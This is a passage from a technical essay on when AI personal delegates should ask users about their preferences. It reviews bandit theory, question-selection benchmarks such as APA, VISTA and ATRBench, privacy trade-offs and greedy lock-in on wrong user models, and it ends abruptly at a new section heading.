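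The exponent is 2/3, rather than the 1/2 of ordinary bandits, because similar options are hard to tell apart and each question incurs the same loss, *c*, however little the options differ. Suppose two hotels differ by Δ in their average value to the user. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² noisy reports, for a total loss of *c*/Δ², while settling on the worse hotel loses *T*Δ. The two losses are equal when Δ = (*c*/*T*)^(1/3), and both are then *c*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit problem, each test of the worse hotel loses only Δ, so testing similar hotels loses little and the worst case is √*T*.

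With an asking cost of 0.5 and 500 decisions, the break-even gap between the two hotels is 0.1. At that gap, finding out which hotel is better would take about 100 questions and cost 50, as much as choosing the worse hotel every time. If the gap is smaller, the delegate should pick either hotel without asking. These figures overstate the number of questions needed to learn standing preferences, because one answer about aisle seats gives far more information than one report on a hotel stay.

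Tucker's learner can ask only about the option it took, much like a delegate that asks "How was the hotel?" after each trip. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, let the learner buy a report on any option, including ones it didn't take. That is closer to asking the woman what she would think of a hotel. With *N* options and a price of *c* per report, their algorithm guarantees regret of the order

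(*cN* ln *N*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3) + √*T* ln *N*

The guarantee holds however the rewards change, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Being free to ask about any option therefore doesn't change the exponent. Because this regret includes a penalty for the reports, the number of questions can grow roughly as *T*^(2/3), and the share of decisions with a question falls roughly as 1/*T*^(1/3).

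### Stopping for good

Krueger and colleagues argue that a learner with stable rewards should ask questions for a while and then stop permanently. If the learner doesn't ask a question today because it isn't worth asking, it won't be worth asking tomorrow either, since the learner will have the same information and one fewer decision that the answer could improve.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) turned this into a theorem. For any policy that scatters its questions over time, a second policy can ask its questions first and do no worse on average. The second policy simulates the original, carries out all the rounds with questions, then picks at random one of the actions that the original would have taken without asking and repeats it to the end. Total regret again grows as *T*^(2/3) in the worst case, but only as log *T* if one option is clearly better than the rest.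 The paper also allows some questions to carry a higher penalty than others, and its algorithm can avoid a high-penalty question by asking lower-penalty ones about similar options. A delegate might likewise learn about its user's budget from a few choices between hotels, without asking what she earns.

The theorem assumes the same decision in every round, so every answer matters from the beginning. A delegate doesn't know whether its user will ever book a flight, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier advice to wait until an answer matters. The argument for ceasing to ask also fails in new situations. If the user starts travelling with a baby, her delegate has a reason to ask again, however confident it was about her solo trips.

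Learning about a user who changes is harder still. In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) designed algorithms for a learner that sees the circumstances of each decision but doesn't know in advance whether the environment is stable. One of them keeps regret to the order of log *T* if it is stable, and to about *T*^(2/3) if it isn't. In a stable environment, the learner becomes confident and rarely requests reports, but in a changing one it has to keep requesting them. This supports a delegate asking less often over the years without ever stopping completely. However, the log *T* guarantee weakens badly if some circumstances are very rare, and a personal life contains many rare ones.

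Even under guarantees for changing environments, low regret is a poor sign that a delegate has kept up with its user, because these guarantees compare the learner with the best fixed policy. Suppose the woman wants aisle seats for the first half of the year and window seats for the second, with nothing in the circumstances of each flight to mark the change. Always booking the same kind of seat is right half the time, so a delegate that is wrong on half of her flights has no regret.

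### Asking the same thing twice

Real answers are sometimes wrong, so a delegate may want to check one before relying on it for years. Suppose a user prefers one of two options, the delegate starts with no idea which, and each answer is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the delegate asks three times and goes with the majority, it is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

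If an error costs 1 per decision, two extra questions save 0.072 per decision. Over 20 decisions they save 1.44, so three questions beat one if a question costs less than 0.72. Over 5 decisions they save only 0.36, and a question must cost less than 0.18. At a cost of 0.30 per question, the expected total loss from errors and questions is:

| Questions | Chance of being right | Loss over 5 decisions | Loss over 20 decisions | Loss over 200 decisions |
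|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 20.30 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 1.04 | 1.46 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 3.21 |

Under the best of these schedules, the delegate asks once for 5 decisions, three times for 20, and five times for 200. It can do better by asking the third question only if the first two answers disagree, which happens 18% of the time. After the first question, it then asks an average of 1.18 more instead of 2, and it is right just as often. With this rule, checking is worthwhile over 20 decisions if the burden of each question is below about 1.22.

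As with Boutilier's ring of outcomes, a delegate that looks only one question ahead would never check. After one answer, it is 90% sure. If a second answer agrees, it keeps its choice, and if the second disagrees, it is back to even odds and gains nothing by switching. Krueger and colleagues describe the same failure in bandits, where a single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so a short-sighted learner stops asking too early.

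Their remedy is to value a run of questions together. The delegate estimates how many answers in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It asks only if the cost of the whole run is below a set fraction of the loss it expects from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 decisions, this rule never quite beat the best competing rule, but it performed well at both moderate and high asking costs. Some competing rules ignored the cost of asking and sometimes performed poorly.

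The arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent. If the woman misreads the question, she will probably misread it the same way next time, so three answers may be worth little more than one. Rewording the question or looking at what she booked for herself last year would be a better check than repeating it. Answering the same question three times may also irritate her.

### Uncertainty and prediction

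The simplest rule in active learning is to ask about whatever the model is least sure of. It did badly with BusyBody, and it could also fail a travel delegate. Suppose the delegate thinks its user is equally likely to prefer jazz or classical music in a hotel lobby, and is 80% sure that she puts price before comfort. Its uncertainty is 1 bit about the music and 0.72 bits about price, so under this rule it asks about music, even though the answer predicts none of her bookings.

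Expected predictive information gain scores a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about a chosen set of later answers. If a user takes the cheaper flight 90% of the time when price comes first for her and 20% of the time when comfort does, learning her priority removes an average of 0.28 bits of uncertainty about her next flight. It probably helps predict her choices of hotels and restaurants too.

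*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) uses this score to learn a person's values from survey questions. It represents each person by 32 numbers and keeps a probability distribution over them. To choose a question, the system draws 64 possible versions of the person from that distribution and estimates how each would answer. It picks the question whose answer would be most informative about the answers it has to predict, updates the distribution with the reply, and repeats. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. The resulting profile steers a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, towards the person's likely choices.

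Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with computerized adaptive testing (CAT), the standard method for adaptive questionnaires. CAT places each person on a single scale and asks the questions that best locate them on it. They tested both methods on answers from the World Values Survey, opinions and beliefs from the PrimeX survey, and simulated diners choosing between dishes. The gain in the table is the improvement in predicting answers the system hadn't seen. For the two surveys, 100% is the gain from a person's full set of answers, and for the diners it is each method's own gain after 20 questions.

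| Data | VISTA: questions asked | VISTA: share of gain | CAT: questions asked | CAT: share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (131 available) | 8.1 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX (33 available) | about 8.4 | 62.5% | 9.6–10 | 58.3% |
| Simulated diners (limit of 20) | 14.7 | 95.6% | 10.0 | 93.4% |

On the World Values Survey, one question produced 43.5% of the gain and two produced 70.1%. Asking ten questions added only 0.32 percentage points of accuracy over VISTA's stopping point, which was not statistically significant. The paper's figures for CAT's best result on this survey range from about 35% to 42%, but VISTA is far ahead of all of them. On PrimeX the difference between the methods was not significant, and with the diners CAT stopped earlier for a similar share of its gain. CAT also predicts with a cruder model of the person, so the comparison doesn't isolate the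 effect of the choice of questions.

The gain was small. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, with all of a person's answers available, the steered language model predicted 64.9% of the unseen answers correctly, against 63.3% when Xu and colleagues steered it towards the average respondent. The part of VISTA that infers values did better when it predicted answers directly, with 78.9% against 72.7%. So the language model used only some of the information in the answers, and a stronger model than this small one from 2024 might use more.

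A delegate would have to change VISTA's stopping rule and its score before using the method. The stopping rule ignores the burden of each question and the horizon over which the answers will be used, so it would ask as many questions of a user who flies once as of one who flies every week. The score weights all predictions equally, although a wrong guess about a non-refundable ticket costs the user more than one about a restaurant. VISTA also starts with a known set of survey items to predict, while a delegate has to forecast its user's future tasks. It can make part of that forecast without asking the user. Krueger and colleagues observe that an agent can often learn how its environment works without asking questions, and that it sometimes does best to learn this first and then decide what to ask. For example, the delegate could read the user's calendar for next year before asking anything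 about flights.

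## Choosing which preferences to ask about for later use

While booking a hotel, a delegate could ask its user about aisle seats, favourite cuisines, meeting times or gift budgets, none of which affect the booking. To choose among these questions, it needs to estimate which answer would most improve its later decisions. Wang and colleagues do this with Active Preference Acquisition (APA), a method that tries out possible answers on sample tasks.

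### How APA picks a question

APA starts from a public catalogue of 27 attributes, such as seat preference, hotel budget and favourite colour. It looks for questions once before the user's first task and again whenever a task arrives:

1. A language model lists up to ten attributes that the delegate doesn't know and writes a question for each. It leaves out anything the user has already stated or refused to answer.
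2. The model gives each of 16 kinds of task a weight for how likely it is to come up. The program turns the weights into probabilities and multiplies them by the number of tasks left, which gives the expected number of flights, dinners, meetings and so on.
3. For each kind of task, the program takes three sample tasks. It runs the task solver without the answer, then with each possible answer, and works out how much better the second choice is on average.
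4. For each kind of task, it multiplies the expected number by the share of samples in which the preference matters and by the average gain in those samples. The sum over all kinds is the future value of the question.
5. It subtracts the asking cost and a charge for disclosure risk.
6. It asks the question with the highest net value per unit of asking cost, as long as the question fits the budget for this task. Then it stores the answer, recalculates and repeats until no affordable question has a positive net value.

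In the seat example, ten tasks remain, and the model predicts that three will be flights. If the preference matters in two of the three sample flights and knowing it improves each of those choices by 0.06, the answer is worth 3 × 2/3 × 0.06 = 0.12. Asking lowers the value by 0.075 and carries no disclosure risk, so the net value is 0.045 and the delegate asks. If the model predicted only one flight, the answer would be worth 0.04, and the delegate would keep the question for later.

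The third step doesn't bother the user, because the solver works on made-up tasks. It also makes the score depend on what an answer changes rather than on how important the answer sounds to a language model.

The last step ranks questions by net value per unit of asking cost, a shortcut that can miss the best choice. With a budget of 0.5, the delegate picks a question with a net value of 0.06 and an asking cost of 0.2 over one with a net value of 0.10 and an asking cost of 0.4, because the first has the higher ratio (0.30 against 0.25). The second question then no longer fits the budget, so the delegate gains 0.06 when it could have gained 0.10. The loss is often small because the delegate can still ask the second question at the next task, but Wang and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for the rule.

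### Results with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 simulated users in a benchmark called ActiveWebPref. The delegate starts without knowing roughly half of each user's attributes. It then handles ten tasks, such as booking a flight, buying a gift or arranging a meeting, by choosing among invented options. A choice is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and one that breaks a firm limit, such as a maximum budget, is worth 0. Net utility is the total value over the ten tasks minus the penalties for asking and disclosure.

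| Policy | Questions | Value of the ten tasks | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Current-task valuation | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

The oracle knows the user's answers and the actual future tasks. With about two questions per user, it chose as well as the policy that asked everything, so most of the other eleven questions were unnecessary. Asking everything was much worse than never asking.

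APA beat current-task valuation by only 0.091, or about 1.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). APA did slightly worse than current-task valuation when the horizon was one, three or five tasks, and was 0.175 ahead when it was twenty.

The comparison with simple rules is clearer. Wang and colleagues gave several of them the same allowance for asking costs that APA had used. Asking random questions scored 6.234 and following a language model's ranking scored 6.188, both lower than never asking. Without that allowance, the ranking policy asked about every unknown attribute that has no effect on any task, such as favourite colour, while APA asked about none of them. A rule that ranked questions by their largest measured effect on any kind of task, ignoring how often the task would recur, scored 6.683. So most of APA's lead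 over the weaker rules probably comes from running the solver, and a smaller part from accounting for how often tasks recur. The language model was the small Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might well have ranked the questions better.

### Preferences that pay only through reuse

Counting reuse should matter most for amortization-dependent preferences, which no single task justifies asking about. Across 20 tasks, Wang and colleagues found 576 cases in which learning a missing preference was worth the total cost and asking about it fit the budget. In 198 of these cases (34.4%), the value came only from reuse. Current-task valuation acquired 10 of these 198 preferences (5.1%), while APA acquired 159 (80.3%) and the oracle acquired 89 (44.9%).

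Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, APA's net utility was 13.725, against 13.462 for current-task valuation. The difference was significant but only 2%, a third of the gap between current-task valuation and the oracle's 14.267. The benefit is much larger for a few users. Wang and colleagues generated 16,560 more users and kept the 60 with the most preferences of this kind. Among those 60, APA's lead over 20 tasks was 1.296.

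The oracle learned only 44.9% of these preferences, but it gained more from them than APA did, 0.369 per user against 0.307. One reason it learned so few is that it has the answers in advance. If the delegate would book an aisle seat anyway and the user likes aisle seats, the question changes nothing, and the oracle skips it. A real delegate can't tell this before it asks, so it can't skip every question the oracle skips and shouldn't aim for 44.9%.

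The rest of the gap comes from APA's errors. Its ranking of preferences matched the true ranking only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the ten-task test, 38.7% of its questions brought the user no benefit, compared with 2.9% of the oracle's. Wang and colleagues can't say how much of this came from forecasting, from valuing the answers or from the shortcut for choosing among them.

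Timing may also be a factor. The oracle always waited to ask about one of these preferences until the first task that used it, while APA asked earlier in 92 of its 159 cases. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version of APA that calculated the same values but held each question until the first relevant task, though it would probably waste fewer questions.

Forecasting future tasks with the language model did not improve the results. When Wang and colleagues assumed instead that all 16 kinds of task were equally likely, net utility was 6.760, compared with 6.755 with the forecast, and the share of useless questions fell to 34.2%. They suggest that the benchmark may spread its tasks too evenly for a forecast to help, or that Qwen3-8B may be too weak to forecast well.

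I think forecasting can still be useful because real users have lopsided habits. If half of a user's next 20 tasks are flight bookings, the delegate will use her seat preference ten times. A forecast that treats all task types as equally likely would give an expected 1.25 flights, too few to justify a question that needs three uses to break even. The delegate could correct that forecast from her past bookings without asking her anything.

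Also counting a question's benefit to the present task, as the formula for total net value does, did not consistently improve results either. Over 20 tasks, APA had already learned 241 of the 242 preferences that would have been worth asking about for a single task alone.

### Thinking of the question

APA chooses from a complete list of attributes and can calculate each answer's value. Most delegates have neither the list nor the formula, so they have to think of the right question themselves. Wu and colleagues tested this in their benchmark, ATRBench (ATR stands for "ask to remember").

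It has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Each rule conflicts with what a helpful agent would plausibly do by default. In the first phase, the agent handles everyday tasks while the user is online, two for each hidden rule, and may ask about anything. If a question matches a hidden rule, the simulated user states the rule. If the agent asks about a general preference that no hidden rule covers, the user has no strong view.

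In the second phase, the agent gets one task per rule and can rely only on the earlier conversations. The user is offline and can't correct it, so its first relevant action decides whether it passes.

Wu and colleagues ran eight models current in May 2026 under four conditions. In the first, the prompt doesn't mention standing rules. In the second, it explains them, allows the agent to ask about them, and reminds it that questions use up the user's patience. In the third, a stricter prompt requires one such question per task. In the fourth, the agent receives the relevant rule. The table shows the percentage of later tasks that each model got right.

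| Model | No mention of rules | May ask | Must ask once per task | Has the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
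| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

The models could follow the rules once they had them, but they rarely discovered them. The best prompting result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed 15.5% of the gap between its default score and its score with the rule.

When allowed to ask, six of the eight models asked about a standing rule in at most one task in seven. The stricter prompt raised this to about one question per task for every model except MiniMax M2.7, which mostly ignored the prompt. But only 6–10% of the other seven models' questions matched a hidden rule. Claude Opus 4.7 asked about 28 questions per user and learned roughly two of the user's fourteen rules. The scores don't penalize those questions, although a real user would have found them tiresome.

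Some of this failure comes from the benchmark's design. Wu and colleagues kept only rules that an uninformed agent was likely to break, so a default score of 20% doesn't mean that delegates displease their users four times out of five. A real person also has far more than fourteen preferences. A sensible question about a preference that isn't on the benchmark's list counts as a miss, though a real user might have given a useful answer. A broad question, such as "Is there anything I should always know about restaurants?", can bring out at most one rule, though a person might reply with three.

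Still, the gap is too large for these details to explain. It never fell below 62 percentage points in three repeat runs with two of the models. One author also checked 100 of the rules by hand. For three rules, an uninformed agent would have passed anyway, and eight didn't determine the right action. For 19, the everyday tasks contained at least two choices that fitted the rule, so an attentive agent might have guessed the rule without asking.

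The results also suggest that a delegate limited to a few questions would do better to ask how its user shops than how she writes messages. Without any mention of rules, the models passed 48% of the communication tasks but only 8% of the shopping tasks. With the rule, they passed about 90% of both.

A delegate could also build its own list of candidate questions. *NBQ* (2026) describes a profiling method for services that match people with each other. The method starts with a few broad topics, repeatedly splits them into narrower ones and generates questions to cover them. It then asks whichever question should reduce its uncertainty most. The list is more useful to a delegate than the scoring, which has the same weakness as other measures of uncertainty. APA's test with the task solver could replace the scoring.

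### When the user will be out of reach

ActiveWebPref and ATRBench lead to opposite advice about when to ask. In ActiveWebPref, the delegate can reach its user at every task, so it can normally wait to ask until a task depends on the answer. In ATRBench, the user is offline by the time a rule matters, so the delegate has to ask in advance. A real delegate could estimate its chance of reaching its user from how quickly she usually replies, and ask in advance mainly about tasks it expects to do overnight or while she is in meetings.

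Even with a user who is always reachable, a delegate can wait too long within a single task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. These are the results for a set of short tasks with software tools:

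| When the agent got the missing information | Missing: the goal | Missing: which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task, because everything the agent had done by then was based on a guess. Information about the data lost value more slowly. Each group had only 5 to 28 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

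ActiveWebPref can't show this effect because each of its tasks is a single choice. In longer tasks, a delegate that waits until an answer matters must still ask before it starts the work that depends on that answer. A travel delegate should ask whether a trip is for work or pleasure before it plans anything, but it can wait to ask which credit card to use until it pays.

Models don't seem to time their questions this way on their own. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in a simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

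### Training models to ask

Models probably ask so little partly because of how developers train them. Usually, people compare single replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) argues that this favours a complete answer based on a guess over a question, because the judges never see what the question would have led to.

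One way to choose a question is to simulate the next turns of the conversation. A request that mentions football, for example, could come from users who mean different sports. For each candidate question, every simulated user replies, the model answers, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties. Training on these scores improved the match between the models' answers and the ones users wanted by 4–5%.

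*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead, scoring a reply by simulating up to three more turns of the conversation and judging the whole exchange. The score rewards task success and engagement with the user, and penalizes length. In tests, a small Llama model trained this way did 18.5% better than the best untrained version on tasks such as editing documents and writing code. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and needed 10.4% less time.

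Both methods teach a model to ask when the answer helps with the present request. They would probably teach it not to ask about aisle seats while booking a hotel. The simulated conversation ends with the hotel, so the answer never improves anything. Under the first method, the tie goes to the reply without a question, and under the second, the question makes the conversation longer. (The reward for engagement might offset that, but it would do so equally for a question about her favourite colour.)

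The training method in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a delegate needs. It rewards the model after each turn for any improvement in its beliefs about the user. In tests with simulated students and people seeking exercise advice, the model learned more about its users and adapted to them better than one trained without this reward.

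But Wan and colleagues also rely on a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best overall. The bonus helps the model discover useful questions during training, but it doesn't make a question worth asking if the question has no benefit to the conversation. To encourage questions for later use, the training would have to give lasting credit for what the model knows about the user by the end of the conversation.

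Two methods from 2026 do count later sessions, but neither trains the agent to ask questions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent helps each simulated user with 20 problems, one per session. Each user has three preferences about how the agent should work, such as wanting the main points at the end. After every session the agent writes notes on what it has learned, and the training rewards notes that capture everything the user revealed. Adding a memory lowered the task success of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by 1.03% before training and raised it by 3.43% after training. But the notes depend on users complaining whenever the agent ignores a preference, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

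Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, train a model on sequences of tasks in the same environment and credit each task with the average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks. In a sequence of four tasks, a model that explores during the first might earn 0.2 on it and 0.8 on each of the rest, while one that doesn't explore might earn 0.4 on every task. Exploring would then lower the first task's reward from 0.4 to 0.2 but raise its credit from 0.4 to 0.65.

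In one game, the model has to cross a frozen lake using four buttons, without knowing which direction each one moves it. The layout stays the same from task to task, so what the model learns in one attempt helps in the next. Training raised its success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth.

A user's standing preferences resemble the layout of the buttons, but Chen and colleagues tested only games and simulated environments, and mention personal assistants as an open question. Pressing a wrong button doesn't annoy anyone, but a question can, so training a delegate would also need a realistic penalty for asking. The training sequences would need to be long enough too, because training on sequences of four tasks won't reward a question that first helps on the tenth. None of these five methods trains a model to ask a user questions for use in later sessions,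 although ActiveWebPref or ATRBench could supply the tasks for such training.

### Collecting too much personal data

Almost any fact about a person might be useful one day, so a delegate that values future use may have a reason to ask about nearly everything. For example, if asking a question loses 0.15 in value and the answer adds 0.01 to each later decision, the gains equal the loss after 15 uses. A delegate that expects to serve its user for decades can expect far more uses than that. Wu and colleagues warn that a system trained to ask for later use could pry, or keep answers for longer than its users expect.

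Asking about preferences for later use can conflict with data minimisation, a standard rule of privacy protection that limits an agent to the data its task needs. A strict reading forbids every question in this section, because the current task doesn't need the answer. A looser reading would allow data for tasks that the user is likely to delegate, but how much it allowed would depend on who forecast those tasks. A company that profits from knowing its users has a motive to predict too many.

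Realistic assumptions about how long answers last remove part of the problem. If an answer has a 90% chance of surviving from one use to the next, it can be expected to last about nine uses. At a gain of 0.01 per use, that adds up to about 0.09, which is less than a penalty of 0.15 for asking. Better estimates also lead to fewer questions. The oracle asked about 2 per user, while APA asked 3.7. But the concern has some basis, because APA led users to disclose a little information that the benchmark counts as risky, while current-task valuation led them to disclose none.

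Wang and colleagues reply that a delegate can apply a penalty for disclosure when choosing questions, as APA does. When they removed this penalty, users' disclosure risk rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while the value of the tasks changed by only 0.007. In this test, the penalty avoided more than a third of the risk with almost no loss to the user. How a delegate selects questions matters even more. With the same allowance for the burden of asking, selecting questions by the language model's ranking of what was worth knowing led to a disclosure risk of 0.339, nearly six times APA's.

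These figures don't show that a privacy cost would stop the most intrusive questions, because the simulated users refuse every request for highly sensitive information. Someone also has to set the cost, and Wang and colleagues describe theirs as modelled, not as a calibrated guarantee of privacy. Assigning a separate cost to each fact doesn't account for what several facts reveal together. A user who asks for halal meals and keeps Friday afternoons free has probably disclosed her religion, even if she declined to state it.

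A one-off penalty for disclosure also ignores how long the answer is stored. Suppose an answer is worth 0.02 a month, the penalty for asking is 0.10 and the penalty for disclosure is 0.30. The benefit equals the combined penalties after 20 months, so a long enough horizon justifies the question. But a stored answer can leak for as long as it exists. If the expected harm from a leak is 0.03 for each month of storage, it always exceeds the benefit, and no horizon justifies the question. A monthly penalty would also give the delegate a reason to delete answers it no longer uses.

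Wang and colleagues also recommend that delegates ask only with the user's consent, and that users be able to see, edit and delete what a delegate has stored. These controls help, but deleting an answer doesn't recall it from a hotel or airline that has already received it. Checking a long profile also takes attention that a delegate is supposed to save.

Users and the delegate may both fail to notice that a stored answer needs editing. In experiments with changing preferences, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found that agents which could only ask before acting rarely asked once their stored preferences were out of date, even though the agents were consistently wrong. Agents that received corrections after acting replaced the old preferences much faster.

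## How early misreadings of a user become permanent

A stored preference can also be wrong from the start. Suppose a user's first stay in a quiet hotel outside a city centre goes badly because of a wedding party downstairs. Her delegate concludes that she dislikes quiet hotels and books central ones from then on. Most of those stays go well, so the delegate grows more confident in its conclusion, even though it never finds out whether she would have liked another quiet hotel. As its confidence grows, asking her seems less useful.

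### A worked example of lock-in

Suppose central hotels satisfy a user 60% of the time and quiet hotels 80%. The delegate, which doesn't know these rates, tries each kind once and then follows a greedy policy, always booking the kind with the higher observed success rate. If the quiet hotel fails and the central one succeeds, the delegate will never book a quiet hotel again, because the observed rate for quiet hotels stays at zero while the rate for central ones can fall but never reach zero. The probability of this start is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

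Once the delegate is locked in, each booking loses 0.2 satisfying stays on average, or 20 over 100 bookings, which is about five years of travel for her. The chance of lock-in is 12%, so the expected loss is 2.4 stays. If one question settles the matter and is as bad for her as losing one satisfying stay, it is worth asking at the start. Asking again at 5% of the bookings would be as bad as losing five stays, about twice the expected loss from lock-in.

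The delegate can do better by asking only when it is about to drop an option after a single trial. The two first stays give different results 44% of the time (0.12 + 0.8 × 0.4), so the expected cost falls to 0.44, while the saving stays at 2.4. This policy breaks even at about 18 bookings, compared with about 42 for always asking at the start.

The 12% is an underestimate because it leaves out the cases where both first stays fail. The delegate then sticks with whichever kind succeeds next, which is the central kind three times out of seven if it breaks ties at random. More trials help less than one might expect. With three of each kind, the delegate still gets stuck on central hotels more than 6% of the time. The quiet hotels fail all three trials in fewer than 1% of cases, but one success in three can also lead the delegate to abandon them, since the central hotels' success rate usually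 stays above a third.

### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when a greedy policy can get stuck like this. Their condition is the existence of a decoy, which is a wrong user model that the delegate's own successes appear to confirm. Let *u* be the true user model and *d* a wrong one that the delegate considers possible. If A is the option that *d* ranks first and B is the user's real favourite, then *d* is a decoy when

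*d*(A) = *u*(A) < *u*(B)

A wrong model of the user is a decoy if it correctly predicts how satisfied the user will be with the option the delegate chooses, even though another option is better. In the hotel example, the decoy is the belief that central hotels satisfy the woman 60% of the time and quiet ones 40%. A delegate that believes this books central hotels, and she is satisfied 60% of the time, as predicted. Quiet hotels would satisfy her more often, but the delegate doesn't book them, so it sees no evidence that its model is wrong.

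The theorem covers any finite set of options and candidate models. If the true user model has no decoy, the greedy policy's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the policy starts with one trial of each option, it has a positive probability of picking the decoy's option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

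The proof that the greedy policy can fail combines two events. First, the early trials of all the other options come out close to what the decoy predicts. Second, the average result of the decoy's option stays close to its true value from then on, as averages tend to do. The events are independent because they concern different options, and each has a positive probability. When both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other model at every step, so the greedy policy never stops using it.

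Without a decoy, enough trials of an inferior option reveal its value, and no model consistent with that value ranks the option first. For example, if the delegate knew that the two satisfaction rates add up to 140%, a long record of 60% for central hotels would show that the rate for quiet ones is 80%, but a delegate would know such a rule for few users. However, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of failure, and the lower bound that Slivkins and colleagues prove for that probability can be tiny.

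Varied circumstances can remove the decoys. Suppose the user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features such as price, departure time and length of journey. Slivkins and colleagues show that no decoy exists if the features of each option vary in enough different ways, independently of the other options. Whatever the delegate books, it sees enough different combinations to work out all the weights. Very small variations are enough in principle, but they make learning slower. So a delegate that never experiments with flights may still learn how its user trades price against time, because fares and timetables change from trip to trip.

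This exception has limits. If a feature belongs to only one option, variety elsewhere doesn't help. A delegate that wrongly believes its user hates sleeping on trains learns nothing about night trains from her flights, so it never books one and never corrects its mistake. Decoys are also common, even in varied circumstances, if the delegate assumes only that similar options have similar values. The whole argument also depends on the delegate seeing how she liked each booking.

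### More data and better beliefs

A longer trial period doesn't solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies a long line of customers who each see all earlier results and choose one of two products, ignoring how experimenting would help later customers. Together they behave like one greedy learner. Even if they start with many samples of both products, they can almost stop choosing the better one. More starting samples make this less likely, but its probability falls much more slowly than that of an unbroken run of failures.

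The failure also persists if the customers are moderately optimistic about uncertain products, or pessimistic to any degree. It persists even if they are Bayesian, have a correct prior, and choose the product with the highest expected value. A delegate that updates its beliefs carefully can therefore still fail if it always takes the option that looks best. UCB and Thompson sampling avoid the failure because they allow for much more uncertainty. A small share of strongly optimistic customers also helps a lot, which suggests that a delegate needs to experiment only occasionally.

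In a follow-up, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each customer make several decisions in a row, so some experimenting benefits the customer within their own short episode. With a small cost per try, the group still gives up on the better option with positive probability, however long the episodes are. The main result covers two options that either succeed or fail. A delegate that asks only when the answer helps with the current trip is in a similar position. It ignores the value of the answer for its user's later trips, as each customer ignores its value for later customers, so its questions over many trips may not add up to enough exploration.

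Economists studied such permanent errors much earlier, under the name of incomplete learning. In Michael Rothschild's 1974 paper "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing", a shop doesn't know how customers will respond to two possible prices. Even if it experiments in the best way for a shop that values present profits above future ones, it has some chance of settling on the worse price permanently. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer generalised this in 1988. In their analysis, a decision-maker's beliefs always settle, but they can settle on an error if the action that looks best under that error produces no evidence against it.

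Rothschild's shop plans ahead and can still make a permanent error, so such an error isn't always a sign of bad planning. If the woman expects to make only 15 more hotel bookings, the lock-in has an expected loss of 0.36. That is less than the 0.44 for asking when the first two stays disagree, so the delegate should accept the risk. The greedy delegate's mistake is accepting the same risk when 100 bookings remain.

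### Silence and acceptance as evidence

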